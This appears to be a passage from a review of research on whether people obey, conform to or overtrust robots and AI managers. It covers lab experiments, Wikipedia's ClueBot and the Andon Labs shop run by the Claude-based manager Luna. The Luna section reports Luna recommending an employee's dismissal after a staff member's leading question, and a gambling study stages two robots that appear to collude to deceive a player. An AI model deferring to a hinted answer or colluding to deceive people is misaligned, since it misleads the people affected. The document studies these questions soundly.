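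In the first two experiments, Cao and colleagues gave the power to either a robot or a human. They told some participants a good reason for this, others a bad reason, and the rest no reason. The reasons concerned the leader's competence and how fairly the leader was chosen. People complied more with the robot when its power seemed legitimate than when it seemed illegitimate.

People complied more with the same kind of robot leader when it had been appointed for a good reason than for a bad one, which is hard to explain if people simply dislike robot leaders. The good reason may have raised compliance, or the bad one may have lowered it. To find out whether explaining a robot's appointment is worth the trouble, a designer would need to compare compliance with and without an explanation.

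Competence is also an awkward way to vary legitimacy. A participant who learns that the robot leads because it is good at the task has a reason to follow its advice even if she doesn't care who has the right to lead. Varying the fairness of the selection procedure gives cleaner evidence. A robot chosen as leader by a fair draw is no better at allocating anything than one chosen by a rigged draw, so any extra compliance must come from something other than expertise.

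In the third experiment, Cao and colleagues offered no ready-made reasons and let participants form their own view of the leader. People saw the robot leader as less legitimate than the human leader and complied with it less. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor:

$$c = c' + a\times b$$

Here $c$ is the whole difference in compliance between the two leaders, $a$ is the difference in perceived legitimacy, and $b$ is how much compliance changes with each point of legitimacy. What remains, $c'$, is the part that legitimacy doesn't explain. Suppose people complied 5 percentage points less with the robot and rated it one point lower on legitimacy, and each point went with 4 percentage points of compliance. Legitimacy would then account for four fifths of the gap. (These numbers are invented.)

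Cao and colleagues found that lower legitimacy accounted for the reduced compliance. But the link between legitimacy and compliance ($b$) is a correlation, and, as in the obedience studies, people's behaviour may have shaped their view of the leader. The first two experiments reduce this concern because the researchers set the explanations themselves, though they acknowledge that these changed people's sense of legitimacy only weakly.

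*When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that legitimacy helps explain when employees comply with software that leads them, together with social presence, the feeling that somebody is there. The paper sets out a framework for studies, so this is a hypothesis rather than a result.

### Compliance without authority

People can also comply more with a robot while thinking it has less authority. Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), wanted a robot that people would follow without anyone appointing it. They first asked 11 researchers how they keep participants from suspecting that a hidden person is operating a robot. The researchers said they limited the robot's conversation and senses, and kept its delays and movements consistent.

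Chang and colleagues then did the reverse with a Pepper robot that could talk about anything, paused for irregular lengths of time, moved at uneven speeds and knew what people were doing without looking at them. In an online experiment, 942 people watched the robot on video and received requests from it. The unusual behaviours led participants to comply with more requests, even though they rated the robot's authority lower.

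The researchers had designed the behaviours to suggest either great ability or a human at the controls. People may have followed the robot because it seemed clever, or because they felt watched, without thinking that it had any right to direct them. Survey answers about whether a robot seems authoritative could therefore be a poor guide to whether people will do as it says. A worker may also accept that a robot is his supervisor and still ignore it.

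Other robots have had authority because they resembled a respected person. Chang and colleagues describe an android that looked like a famous professor and persuaded people to do questionable things, such as shredding documents, but only if those people knew of the professor's achievements. Robots without such a source of authority often get little respect. In another study that Chang and colleagues cite, people ignored a robot that asked them to keep a safe distance from each other.

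### Fitting the results together

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare the robot leader with different things.

| Experiment | What the robot in charge had | What the researchers compared it with | Deference to the robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues, 2004 | A title | The same robot as peer or subordinate | No significant difference |
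| Saunderson and Nejat, 2021 | The role of experimenter | The same robot as helper | Lower |
| Hou and colleagues, 2023 | Power that the human lacked | A human with different advice | Higher |
| Cao and colleagues, 2026 | A good reason for its power | A robot with a bad reason | Higher |
| Cao and colleagues, 2026 | Power without a ready-made reason | A human leader | Lower |

A robot leader can have more influence than a human without power but less than a human leader. It can also do better with a good reason for its position than with a bad one. These findings are compatible. Saunderson and Nejat's result stands out because their robot would have had more influence without the role of leader.

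The source of the robot's power may explain this. Pepper was already in charge when people arrived, and nobody told them why. If Cao and colleagues are right about legitimacy, putting a leader in charge this way is unlikely to work well. The human experimenter in the other group explained what Pepper was for, which may have provided the missing legitimacy.

The tasks also differed. A memory test has a right answer, which participants try to remember for themselves, and being in charge does not make a robot's answer more likely to be right. When a team must decide how to allocate something under uncertainty, somebody has to settle it, and a leader's view carries weight partly because deciding is the leader's job. Formal authority should therefore matter more for questions about what a team will do than for questions of fact. This would also fit the Lego workshop, where the robot settled who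 would fetch which kit and nobody had a firm opinion beforehand.

No experiment described here has tested this. A study could use both of Pepper's roles and both kinds of task, and tell half the participants why the robot was appointed. If legitimacy is what matters, this explanation should help the robot more as experimenter than as helper. If people mainly distrust an experimenter who gives hints, the explanation should have little effect in the memory test, and resistance should weaken in the allocation task.

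Saunderson also thinks the result depends on how unfamiliar social robots were in North America in 2021. People who have worked with a competent robot for a year have reasons to trust it that his participants lacked. They also know its failures, and mistakes may reduce trust in a robot more when it is a supervisor than when it is a subordinate. Karli et al. (2023) studied this question with robots in a cooking scenario.

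### Software that judges people's work

The robots in these experiments had authority only until the session ended. The best evidence so far on machines with lasting authority over people's work concerns software without a body. It shows how people respond to a machine's decisions, but not what effect a physical robot has.

In a study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Jason Thatcher and four colleagues examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a bot that removed vandalism from Wikipedia. Katy Marquardt Hill of the University of Colorado Boulder describes the study in *The rise of the bot boss* (2026). The bot evaluated volunteers, so the study is not evidence about paid staff, although Thatcher draws lessons from it for workplaces.

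ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism. A bot can look accurate to the people who run it and still seem unjust to many of the people it overrules. A contributor whose honest edit disappears cares about how often the bot's removals are wrong. In a made-up example with the same 70% catch rate, 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism, and the bot removes 350 of them along with 1% of the honest edits. It therefore removes 95 honest edits, and more than one in five of its removals are mistakes.

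The researchers analysed the weeks of public debate that editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders held while the bot awaited approval. Contributors objected to its judgements, so the developers refined its rules and limited its authority, and contributors gained formal ways to challenge its decisions. Hill reports that the bot's error rate fell over time.

Thatcher stresses that contributors could not change the bot themselves but could appeal to a committee that instructed the developers. Contributors therefore had to accept the legitimacy of a procedure run by people, which governed the bot, rather than accept the bot itself as a judge. This fits the experiments in which fair procedure made a robot's power more acceptable.

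Wikipedia's contributors are well placed to resist a bot, however, because they are used to arguing about rules in public and can leave without losing any income. A warehouse worker whose employer introduces a bot to rate his speed usually has neither advantage. He may object just as strongly but still comply because he needs the wage. The public debates on Wikipedia also include only the people who spoke up, so researchers cannot tell from them how many others accepted the bot or quietly stopped editing.

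### The shop with an AI manager

In the spring of 2026, the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI system that runs on versions of Anthropic's Claude. Luna is software, so it deals with staff through messages and calls, and people do the physical work. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, lists the bank account, stock and hiring among the things Luna controls. That August, Perrigo (2026) reported in the Time article *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* that Luna had dismissed an employee.

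The shop gave Luna far more authority than the laboratory robots had, including a job title, money to spend and a say in whether people kept their jobs. But Luna had less power than the headlines suggested. The employees' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs staff could also step in, and they guided much of the dismissal.

The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an employee handbook months earlier, but the document dropped out of its limited working memory, and it let the lateness pass. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) summarises what happened next from the management logs that Time had seen:

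1. A member of Andon Labs' staff prompted Luna to look up the handbook.
2. Luna reviewed it and recommended a formal warning.
3. The staff member told Luna that several conversations with the employee about lateness had already taken place offline.
4. The staff member pointed to other problems on the employee's shifts and asked Luna to think about "if this is really the right fit".
5. Luna recommended dismissal.

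Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, admitted to *Time* that this was a leading question. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

This puts Luna at level 4 or 5 on the ten-step scale of automation, where a machine suggests an action and a person decides whether it happens. Even that overstates Luna's role, since the person had hinted at the answer first. The clearest deference in the episode was by Luna to its human overseer. Luna may not have changed its recommendation only to please, because the new information about earlier conversations was a fair reason to go beyond a warning. But the logs don't show what it would have recommended after hearing the facts without the hint.

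Andon Labs said that most models would have made the same decision, and News Anyway reports that the lab replayed the scenario with seven models. The replays help show whether Luna's model was unusual, but if they included the leading question, they don't show whether an AI manager would have dismissed the employee on its own.

An arrangement like this can blur who is responsible, because the lab can say that the AI decided even though the AI's decision depended on what the lab told it. It also matters to the employee that the rules went unenforced for months. Someone who knows that lateness is against the rules may still think it unfair when a manager who has always said not to worry suddenly enforces them. Petersson argued that the dismissal was not unethical, because a human manager would have acted much sooner. That is relevant to whether the employee deserved to lose the job, but not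 to whether the manager had been consistent.

Luna was otherwise a lenient boss. News Anyway reports that in July an employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on a different Claude model, recorded no issue. Petersson expects that future models may be less forgiving because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals.

Petersson also told Time that Luna's management and business decisions had contributed to the shop's losses. The shop's balance fell from \$100,000 to \$61,186 in five months. News Anyway gives the rent as \$7,500 a month, or \$37,500 over five months. If the shop paid its rent from that account, the rent alone would nearly equal the drop, so the drop is weak evidence of how well Luna manages people.

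Felix Carson, one of the remaining employees, called Luna a lenient manager, but also said of having an AI boss: "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* relays the remark from Time. In an unpaid experiment, Carson might have walked out, and a researcher would have recorded low compliance. At work, real authority can keep people in place even without legitimacy, so full staffing doesn't show that employees accept the machine's right to lead.

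One shop can show that an AI system can hold a manager's job in some form and reveal problems nobody had planned to test, such as a manager forgetting its own rules, but it cannot show how employees in general respond to AI managers. According to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*, Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal. They had chosen to work there, and there is no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with. The employee may have been late because Luna never objected, or for reasons unrelated to Luna.

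Andon Labs also benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup. This doesn't make the logs false, but it gives the lab a reason to present a decision as the machine's own even though lab staff had prompted it.

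## Changing one's answer to match a group of robots

People may also change an answer because several robots give a different one, even if the robots have no title and make no requests. Most studies of this kind of conformity adapt Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments.

### Asch's design and two reasons to conform

Asch showed a group one line and asked which of three others had the same length. Only one member was a real participant, and he answered after most or all of the others, who were confederates. In 12 of the 18 rounds, called the critical rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone were right 99% of the time, but participants in the group gave its wrong answer in about a third of the critical rounds. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) puts the figure at 37%, while *Children conform, adults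 resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) puts it at 32% and adds that a quarter of participants never conformed.

Asch also varied the group. Three confederates were enough for the full effect, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that a single ally who broke the unanimity cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. People who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group.

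In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons to conform. In informational conformity, a person is unsure and believes that the others know better. In normative conformity, she goes along because she doesn't want to stand out. Answering in private removes only the second reason, because she still knows what the others answered.

A simple calculation shows when others' answers are worth following. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person is right with probability $q$, each of $n$ robots is right with probability $p$, and everyone makes mistakes independently. If all the robots contradict her, the probability that they are right is:

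$$P=\frac{p^n(1-q)}{p^n(1-q)+(1-p)^n q}$$

Suppose a person disagrees with three robots that all give the same answer. If she and the robots are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the robots' answer has an 84% chance of being right, so she should change hers. If the question is so easy that she is right 99% of the time, while the robots are still right 70% of the time, that chance falls to 11% and she should keep her answer. Three robots that run the same software and always make the same mistakes count as one. If everyone is right 70% of the time, their answer is then no more likely to be right than hers.

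Asch's task of comparing line lengths was easy, so most of the conformity he found was probably normative, meaning that people went along with the group to avoid standing out. An experiment that replaces his confederates with robots therefore mainly tests whether people mind standing out among robots.

### Adults and children among small humanoid robots

The first such test, reported in *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues, 2014), found that people conformed to other people but not to robots, both when judging lines and when forming the past tense of verbs. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016), by the same team, describes the same design in more detail and may draw on the same sessions. Students in New Zealand did the tasks alone, with four physical Nao robots, or with four human confederates. The robots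 wore different outfits and spoke with the confederates' recorded voices.

In the verb task, the confederates always used the regular "-ed" ending, even when it was wrong, as in "runned". The student then gave the past tense of a different verb, so she could copy the pattern but not the answer. The table shows how often students used the regular ending.

| Type of verb | Alone | With four robots | With four people |
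|---|---|---|---|
| Only an irregular past tense is correct ("ran") | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Both forms are in use ("weaved" or "wove") | 39% | 43% | 59% |

Students used the regular ending slightly more often with the robots than alone, but the difference was not significant. Only 19 students sat with the robots, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. On easy lines, they made errors in 1% of rounds with the robots and 2% alone.

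After a short warm-up, the humans and the robots both chose the wrong line in every round. Students still conformed to the humans, which suggests that they cared what the humans, but not the robots, would think of them.

Vollmer and colleagues got the same result with 60 adults, who judged lines alone, with three human confederates or with three Nao robots. The adults made significantly more mistakes when the humans were wrong, but not when the robots were. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, who judged the lines alone or with the robots. The children made more mistakes with the robots than alone, but only in rounds where the robots were wrong, so the novelty of the robots had not simply distracted them.

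Vollmer and colleagues report that 74% of the children's wrong answers in the critical rounds matched the robots'. Bower, who covered the study for Science News, wrote instead that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers, which would be a much larger effect. If the researchers compared the 74% with an even split, their test statistic corresponds to 48 matching answers among 65 errors. That would be about 18% of the 264 answers that the 22 children with robots gave in the critical rounds. Some of those matches were probably ordinary errors, because a child who picks one of the two wrong lines at random will match the robots half the time.

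The children may have believed the robots or wanted to fit in. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may also have deferred to the adult experimenter who had presented the robots. The study had no group of child confederates, who are hard to train, so its results don't show whether robots influence children more or less than other children do. The results also don't show at what age people begin to resist, because nobody between 9 and 18 took part.

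The adults may have resisted because the Nao robots they met were small. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults might form social bonds only with larger robots.

### A game without an obvious answer

Salomons and colleagues thought that adults had ignored the robots in earlier experiments because the robots were obviously wrong. They therefore had 30 adults play a game based on Dixit, in which a player picks which of six whimsical drawings best fits a word such as "irony". The other players were three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped robots 15 cm tall.

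Each round had five steps:

1. The participant chose a drawing on a tablet.
2. A shared screen showed how many players had chosen each drawing, but not who had chosen what.
3. The participant kept or changed her answer.
4. A fourth robot, shown on video, announced the correct answer.
5. The screen showed everyone's final choice by name.

Half of the participants skipped step 2 and were not shown anyone's first choice. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose a plausible drawing that differed from the participant's first choice. Participants who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' drawing 29% of the time, and those who did not see them did so 6% of the time, so seeing the robots' answers accounted for about 23 percentage points of the switching. Salomons and colleagues compare the 29% with Asch's 37%, but the two figures measure different things because Asch's participants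 gave up an answer they could see was right.

The researchers asked participants whether they had really changed their minds or were only going along. Of those who saw the robots' choices, 69% said they had switched because the robots seemed smarter or because a group is usually right, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. In one round, every participant chose the same drawing for the word "control", and none of them switched when the robots disagreed. If people had mainly wanted to fit in, some should have switched in that round too. But it was the fifth of the six critical rounds, and the robots had already been wrong in at least one of the others, so people may have stopped trusting them by then.

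Other answers suggest that participants felt some pressure. Those who saw the robots' choices reported more pressure to change than those who didn't (2.73 against 1.60 on a five-point scale), and participants who felt more pressure switched more often (r = 0.63). The paper describes 1 as "agree" and 5 as "disagree", which would reverse both findings, but this is probably a slip. The final choices were also public, so participants had a reason to avoid standing out. A group that gave its final answers privately would have helped to settle the question. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 63 people that used a similar game to test for both kinds of conformity. It concluded that robots cause both.

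Because the correct answer followed every round, the 2018 experiment also shows how people reacted when the robots had been wrong.

| In the previous critical round, the participant | Switched to the robots' answer in the next one |
|---|---|
| Switched to the robots' answer, which was right | 55% |
| Switched to the robots' answer, which was wrong | 29% |
| Kept an answer that was right | 25% |
| Kept an answer that was wrong | 26% |

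One bad experience roughly halved people's willingness to follow the robots again, and 56% of those who had followed them into a mistake never did so again. But these people still switched about as often in the next critical round as people who had kept their own answer, so they did not become unusually resistant. More surprisingly, people who had ignored the robots and then found that the robots were right were no more willing to follow them the next time (last row). The percentages are imprecise, though, because participants switched only about 26 times in the whole experiment.

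Ambiguity seems to make conformity to robots possible, but it is not enough by itself. Students in the New Zealand experiment ignored the Naos on difficult lines and verbs as well as on easy ones. Those students never learned the correct answers, so the robots had little chance to earn their trust, whereas the MyKeepons were visibly right in some rounds.

### How many robots it takes

In *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (Shiomi and Hagita, 2019), 54 adults judged lines that differed by only 1 to 3 mm, after two, four or six physical Sota robots (28 cm tall) had answered. People followed the wrong answers of six robots significantly more often than those of two or four, and they followed four no more often than two. This differs from Asch's finding that three people have nearly the full effect.

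Nobody judged these lines alone, so it is unclear how many of the matching answers were ordinary mistakes. But the lines were equally hard for all three groups, so ordinary mistakes can't easily explain why six robots had more influence than four. Women conformed more than men and were less confident in their own answers, which would make them more open to information from the robots.

Three robots were enough in the Dixit game, so six is not a general threshold. Fewer robots may be enough when a question is a matter of interpretation than when people can check the answer by looking more closely. All these robots were also small and designed for social contact. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) outlines a planned version with industrial robots, which people in factories are more likely to work beside, but it reports no results.

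### Two robots and human values

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people conform more to a robot that seems to understand human values. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University sat between two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces. They saw images that represented a value and chose which of two keywords fitted better. The researchers had selected images for which both keywords were reasonable. After a participant chose, each robot said its own choice aloud, and the participant could then change their answer.

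Between blocks of these questions, the robots described other images. One robot linked them to human experience, for instance by saying how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other commented only on visual features, such as pastel colours. Afterwards, 82% of participants could tell which robot was meant to be aware of values.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Share of answers changed | Approximate number |
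|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 22.7% | 15 of 66 |
| Only the robot that showed awareness of values | 2.8% | 3 of 106 |
| Only the other robot | 1.0% | 1 of 98 |
| Neither | 0% | 0 of 87 |

The counts, which are derived from the published percentages, show that awareness of values made no detectable difference to what people chose. Participants almost never changed an answer unless both robots disagreed with it. This resembles the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments, except that a participant here with one robot on her side was in the majority, while Asch's participant and his ally were still outnumbered.

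Participants looked mostly at the screen. They looked more at the robot that showed awareness of values than at the other, but the difference was significant only while that robot was speaking (p = 0.044). The researchers suggest this may reflect an implicit preference. It could also mean that the robot said more interesting things. The researchers measured gaze only while the robots and the participant described images, so it's unknown which robot participants looked at when deciding whether to change an answer.

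### When the group includes other people

A worker in a real team would often hear from colleagues as well as robots. Hertz, Shaw and colleagues (2019) studied conformity in groups that mix humans and machines. Pusceddu and colleagues cite that work for the finding that people trust artificial agents more in analytical tasks than in social ones. If this is right, replacing a person in the group with a robot should weaken the group's influence more on questions about feelings than on questions about numbers.

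According to a review in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots than to humans in simple perceptual tasks, but informational conformity to robots increases in very uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions. People may doubt that a robot understands emotions but still follow it because they trust their own judgement even less.

A single robot in a mostly human group may also have some influence. *Adults still can't resist* (2022) argues that people are more likely to meet a robot in such a group than to sit alone among several robots, and concludes that a social robot can induce normative conformity in adults in that setting. This would qualify Vollmer and colleagues' finding, because a person who disagrees with a mostly human group also disagrees with people.

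None of the experiments with robot majorities described here included a second human who disagreed with the robots. Asch's results suggest that such a person would make it much easier for people to keep their own answer. Suppose three robots report nine bricks in a kit, but a worker and her assistant both count eight. The assistant's count gives the worker more evidence for eight, and it also means she isn't alone in disagreeing with the robots. But if adults feel little social pressure from robots, having company should matter less than it did for Asch's participants, and most of the benefit would come from the extra evidence.

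People may also conform more to robots they see as part of their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it belonged to another. A robot that has worked alongside someone for a year might therefore influence that person more than the unfamiliar robots in these laboratories influenced participants.

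### Robots that seem to conspire

Agreement between robots can also make people suspicious. Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, in *Scammed By Robots* (2025), had 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three face-down cards was the ace. They played with two physical robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. The Dealer shuffled the cards and played against the participant, while the Advisor pressed a button to recommend a card. A hidden operator controlled both robots.

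The Advisor was right in the first nine rounds. For half of the participants, it was also right in the tenth. For the other half, it was wrong in a final double-or-nothing bet, and the participant lost all her coins. The two robots then turned to each other and made the same cheerful movement.

In interviews, 18 of the 24 people who lost talked about the robots' intentions. Sixteen said the robots had worked together to deceive them, and only two called it a mistake. One participant said the Advisor had "back-stabbed" her. People who lost also had more negative attitudes towards robots in general than people who won, although the researchers measured this immediately afterwards and the effect may not last.

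The experiment can't separate the effect of the apparent collusion from the effect of losing. Participants who lost had received bad advice, lost their winnings and watched the robots celebrate, any of which could have annoyed them. A version in which the Advisor gave the same bad advice but did not celebrate with the Dealer would show how much the apparent collusion mattered. Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. Participants who lost placed the two robots closer together in a diagram of relationships and rated the Advisor as less warm, but the published test statistics for both results (t = 1.9 and 1.8) fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

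Still, the interviews suggest a risk for teams with several robots. A person who asks two robots for a second opinion may take their agreement as confirmation. If the answer turns out to be wrong, she may take the same agreement as a sign that the robots were never independent. Robots that share software or data often aren't independent, so telling her this in advance could keep her from relying too much on their agreement and from suspecting that they colluded when both are wrong.

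## Following a robot that is wrong

Whether a worker should follow a robot depends on how often each of them is right and on how well she can tell its good reports from its bad ones.

### When deference helps

Suppose a robot tells a worker which part is missing from each kit, and it is right with probability $r$. She accepts its report with probability $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong. Whenever she rejects a report, she checks the kit herself and finds the right answer with probability $h$. The team then gets the right answer with probability:

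$$r\,[a+(1-a)h]+(1-r)(1-b)h$$

The first term covers the kits the robot gets right. The worker either accepts its report, or doubts it, checks, and may reach the same answer. The second term covers the kits the robot gets wrong. The team succeeds on these only if she rejects the report and then finds the right answer.

If the robot is right 80% of the time and the worker 60% of the time, the results are:

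| How the worker responds | Right reports accepted ($a$) | Wrong reports accepted ($b$) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Spots few of the errors | 90% | 60% | 81.6% |
| Spots most of the errors | 90% | 10% | 87.6% |
| Spots every error | 100% | 0% | 92% |

A worker who accepts 60% of the robot's wrong reports does barely better than one who accepts every report. She also doubts a tenth of the right reports, which lowers the team's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4), and she has to make up for this by catching errors. If she accepts more than about 73% of the wrong reports, the team would do better without her checking.

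If she can't tell good reports from bad at all, $a$ and $b$ are equal, and the team's accuracy falls between hers and the robot's. She should then always use her own judgment or always follow the robot, depending on which is right more often.

A very reliable robot is hard to improve on. If the robot is right 99% of the time and the worker doubts a tenth of its correct reports, the team's accuracy is 95.6%, even if she catches nine out of ten errors. Accepting every report would give 99%.

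The formula assumes that the worker is equally accurate whether the robot is right or wrong, but she may also find it harder to judge the kits that the robot gets wrong. It also weights all errors equally, which is reasonable for missing bricks but not for a fire, where a single wrong turn may outweigh a hundred correct ones.

Many experiments on overreliance measure only $b$, because the robot's advice is always bad or doubtful. They can show that people rely on a robot too much, but not whether the same people would have followed good advice just as readily.

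### A guide robot in a simulated fire

The best-known of these experiments used a fake fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a physical robot guide people to a meeting room. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly students, and the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led some people straight to the room, but with others it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

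Participants then filled in a survey and read an article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When a participant opened the door, she saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. She could also leave the way she had come in, through a doorway marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers tested other failures on the remaining volunteers. Toon (2016), in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, reports that people followed the robot even after the researchers told some of them it had broken down.

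People were less willing to follow the robot when it made a mistake during the emergency itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that they found no other way to discourage people from following it. Even then, some people obeyed when the robot directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The main result doesn't clearly show that people relied on the robot too much, because the robot pointed to a real exit and the familiar way out led through smoke. A participant could also reason that a robot that had got lost on the way to a meeting room might still know where the exits were. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance, but only a few people faced that choice. Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot get lost, so the result is compatible with up to about a fifth of people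 in general refusing to follow such a robot.

Toon reports that the researchers suggested the robot became an authority figure in the emergency. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told the World Economic Forum that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. Designing robots to show their limits should help if people overestimate what the robot knows, but it may not help if they are deferring to its role.

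*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later experiment, by Wagner and a colleague, that gave people more reason to hesitate. A virtual robot guided remote participants to a meeting room, with or without making mistakes. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right. Some also saw a crowd running to the left. Participants were either led the whole way by one robot or directed from one robot to the next by robots standing at fixed points.

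| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the whole way | Followed robots at fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

When a robot led the whole way, an earlier mistake lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by at least 33 when there was one. People seem to have forgiven the mistake more easily when they had little else to guide them. A crowd offers another route and evidence that other people think it is safe. In the physical experiment, people had only the robot and their memory of the way in.

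### Odd requests from a faulty home robot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, gave people more obvious reasons to refuse. They tested 40 people one at a time in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each participant was supposedly visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a physical robot greeted them instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

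In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), a companion paper, the same researchers list what the robot then asked for:

1. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters.
2. It asked them to pour orange juice into a plant.
3. It invited them to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe.
4. It gave them the password to the friend's account.

Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to their willingness to do what it asked. Questionnaires about trust can therefore miss overreliance. A manufacturer that finds users have become suitably sceptical of a robot still doesn't know whether they will refuse a bad request.

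The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* states that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. That can't be a share of the 40 participants, since 35 people would be 87.5% and 36 would be 90%. It is probably the share of requests granted, since 40 people with four requests each make 160 requests, and 143 of 160 is 89.4%. If so, participants refused 17 requests, and as many as 17 of the 40 may have refused at least one.

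The requests also differed in how much harm they could do. Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness to comply depended on the type of request, for instance on whether they could undo its effects, as they could after putting letters in a bin but not after pouring orange juice into a plant pot. So participants were not completely passive, even though they ignored the robot's faults.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to explain their decisions. Twenty-six of the 40 said that they had just followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". Six expressed regret. Eight said that they would not normally act this way or that they had complied because it was an experiment.

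Complying may also have been reasonable. A robot in the friend's home might well have information that the letters are junk. Participants could not call the friend to check, and refusing a host's request is awkward. The best evidence of overreliance is that participants complied about as much with the faulty robot, which had misunderstood simple commands minutes earlier, as with the working one.

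### A robot that disagrees at random

In the fire and house studies, people had seen that the robot was unreliable. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, again including Wagner, studied what people do when they can't tell how good a robot is (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024).

Participants played the part of someone who decides on drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, and each photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

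The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whatever the correct answer was. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right.

The first experiment had 135 participants, nearly all of them students. About half sat across from a life-sized humanoid robot, and the others saw a projection of it. The second experiment had 423 online participants, who saw the animated humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, or the same machine giving its verdicts as text.

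| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The drop of 18 percentage points in the laboratory applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over the whole task, participants' accuracy fell by about 9 points, which is still a large drop given that the robot had no useful information.

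The published figures can also be used to estimate how well people told good advice from bad. There were only two possible answers, so whenever the robot and a participant disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If participants' first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the others, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and about 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. They could therefore tell to some extent which of their answers were weak, but not nearly well enough to make up for a robot that guessed.

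The online figures are harder to reconcile. If people had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers, their accuracy would have been about 45%, but the reported figure is 41.3%. This implies that they were more likely to change right answers than wrong ones, whereas Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. Perhaps first answers were more accurate than average in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

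"Overtrust" is a fair description of the outcome, but it is less clear that participants were unreasonable. They had seen the pictures for less than a second, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to a partner described as able to process such images. The robot had also agreed with them in the practice round.

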